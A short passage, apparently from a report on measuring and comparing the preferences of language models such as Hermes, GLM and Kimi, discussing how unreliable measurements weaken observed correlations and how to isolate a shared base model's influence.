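where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of measurements. If the true correlation were 0.60 and the reliabilities were 0.10 and 0.50, the expected correlation would be only 0.13. Hung acknowledges that the data can't distinguish a noisy measurement of Hermes from a real disagreement, and proposes raising the length limit and running the pair again.

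A high correlation between two tuned models built on the same base would also be hard to interpret. GLM and Kimi come from different developers, yet their preferences correlated at 0.95. Models that share a base could agree for the same reasons as these two, such as similar training data or similar judgments about good answers. To isolate the influence of the base, researchers would need several tuned models from each of several bases, and would then check whether models with the same base agree more than models with different bases. Even that would not show what the base model itself tends to choose, because later training could have replaced its preferences in every tuned version.
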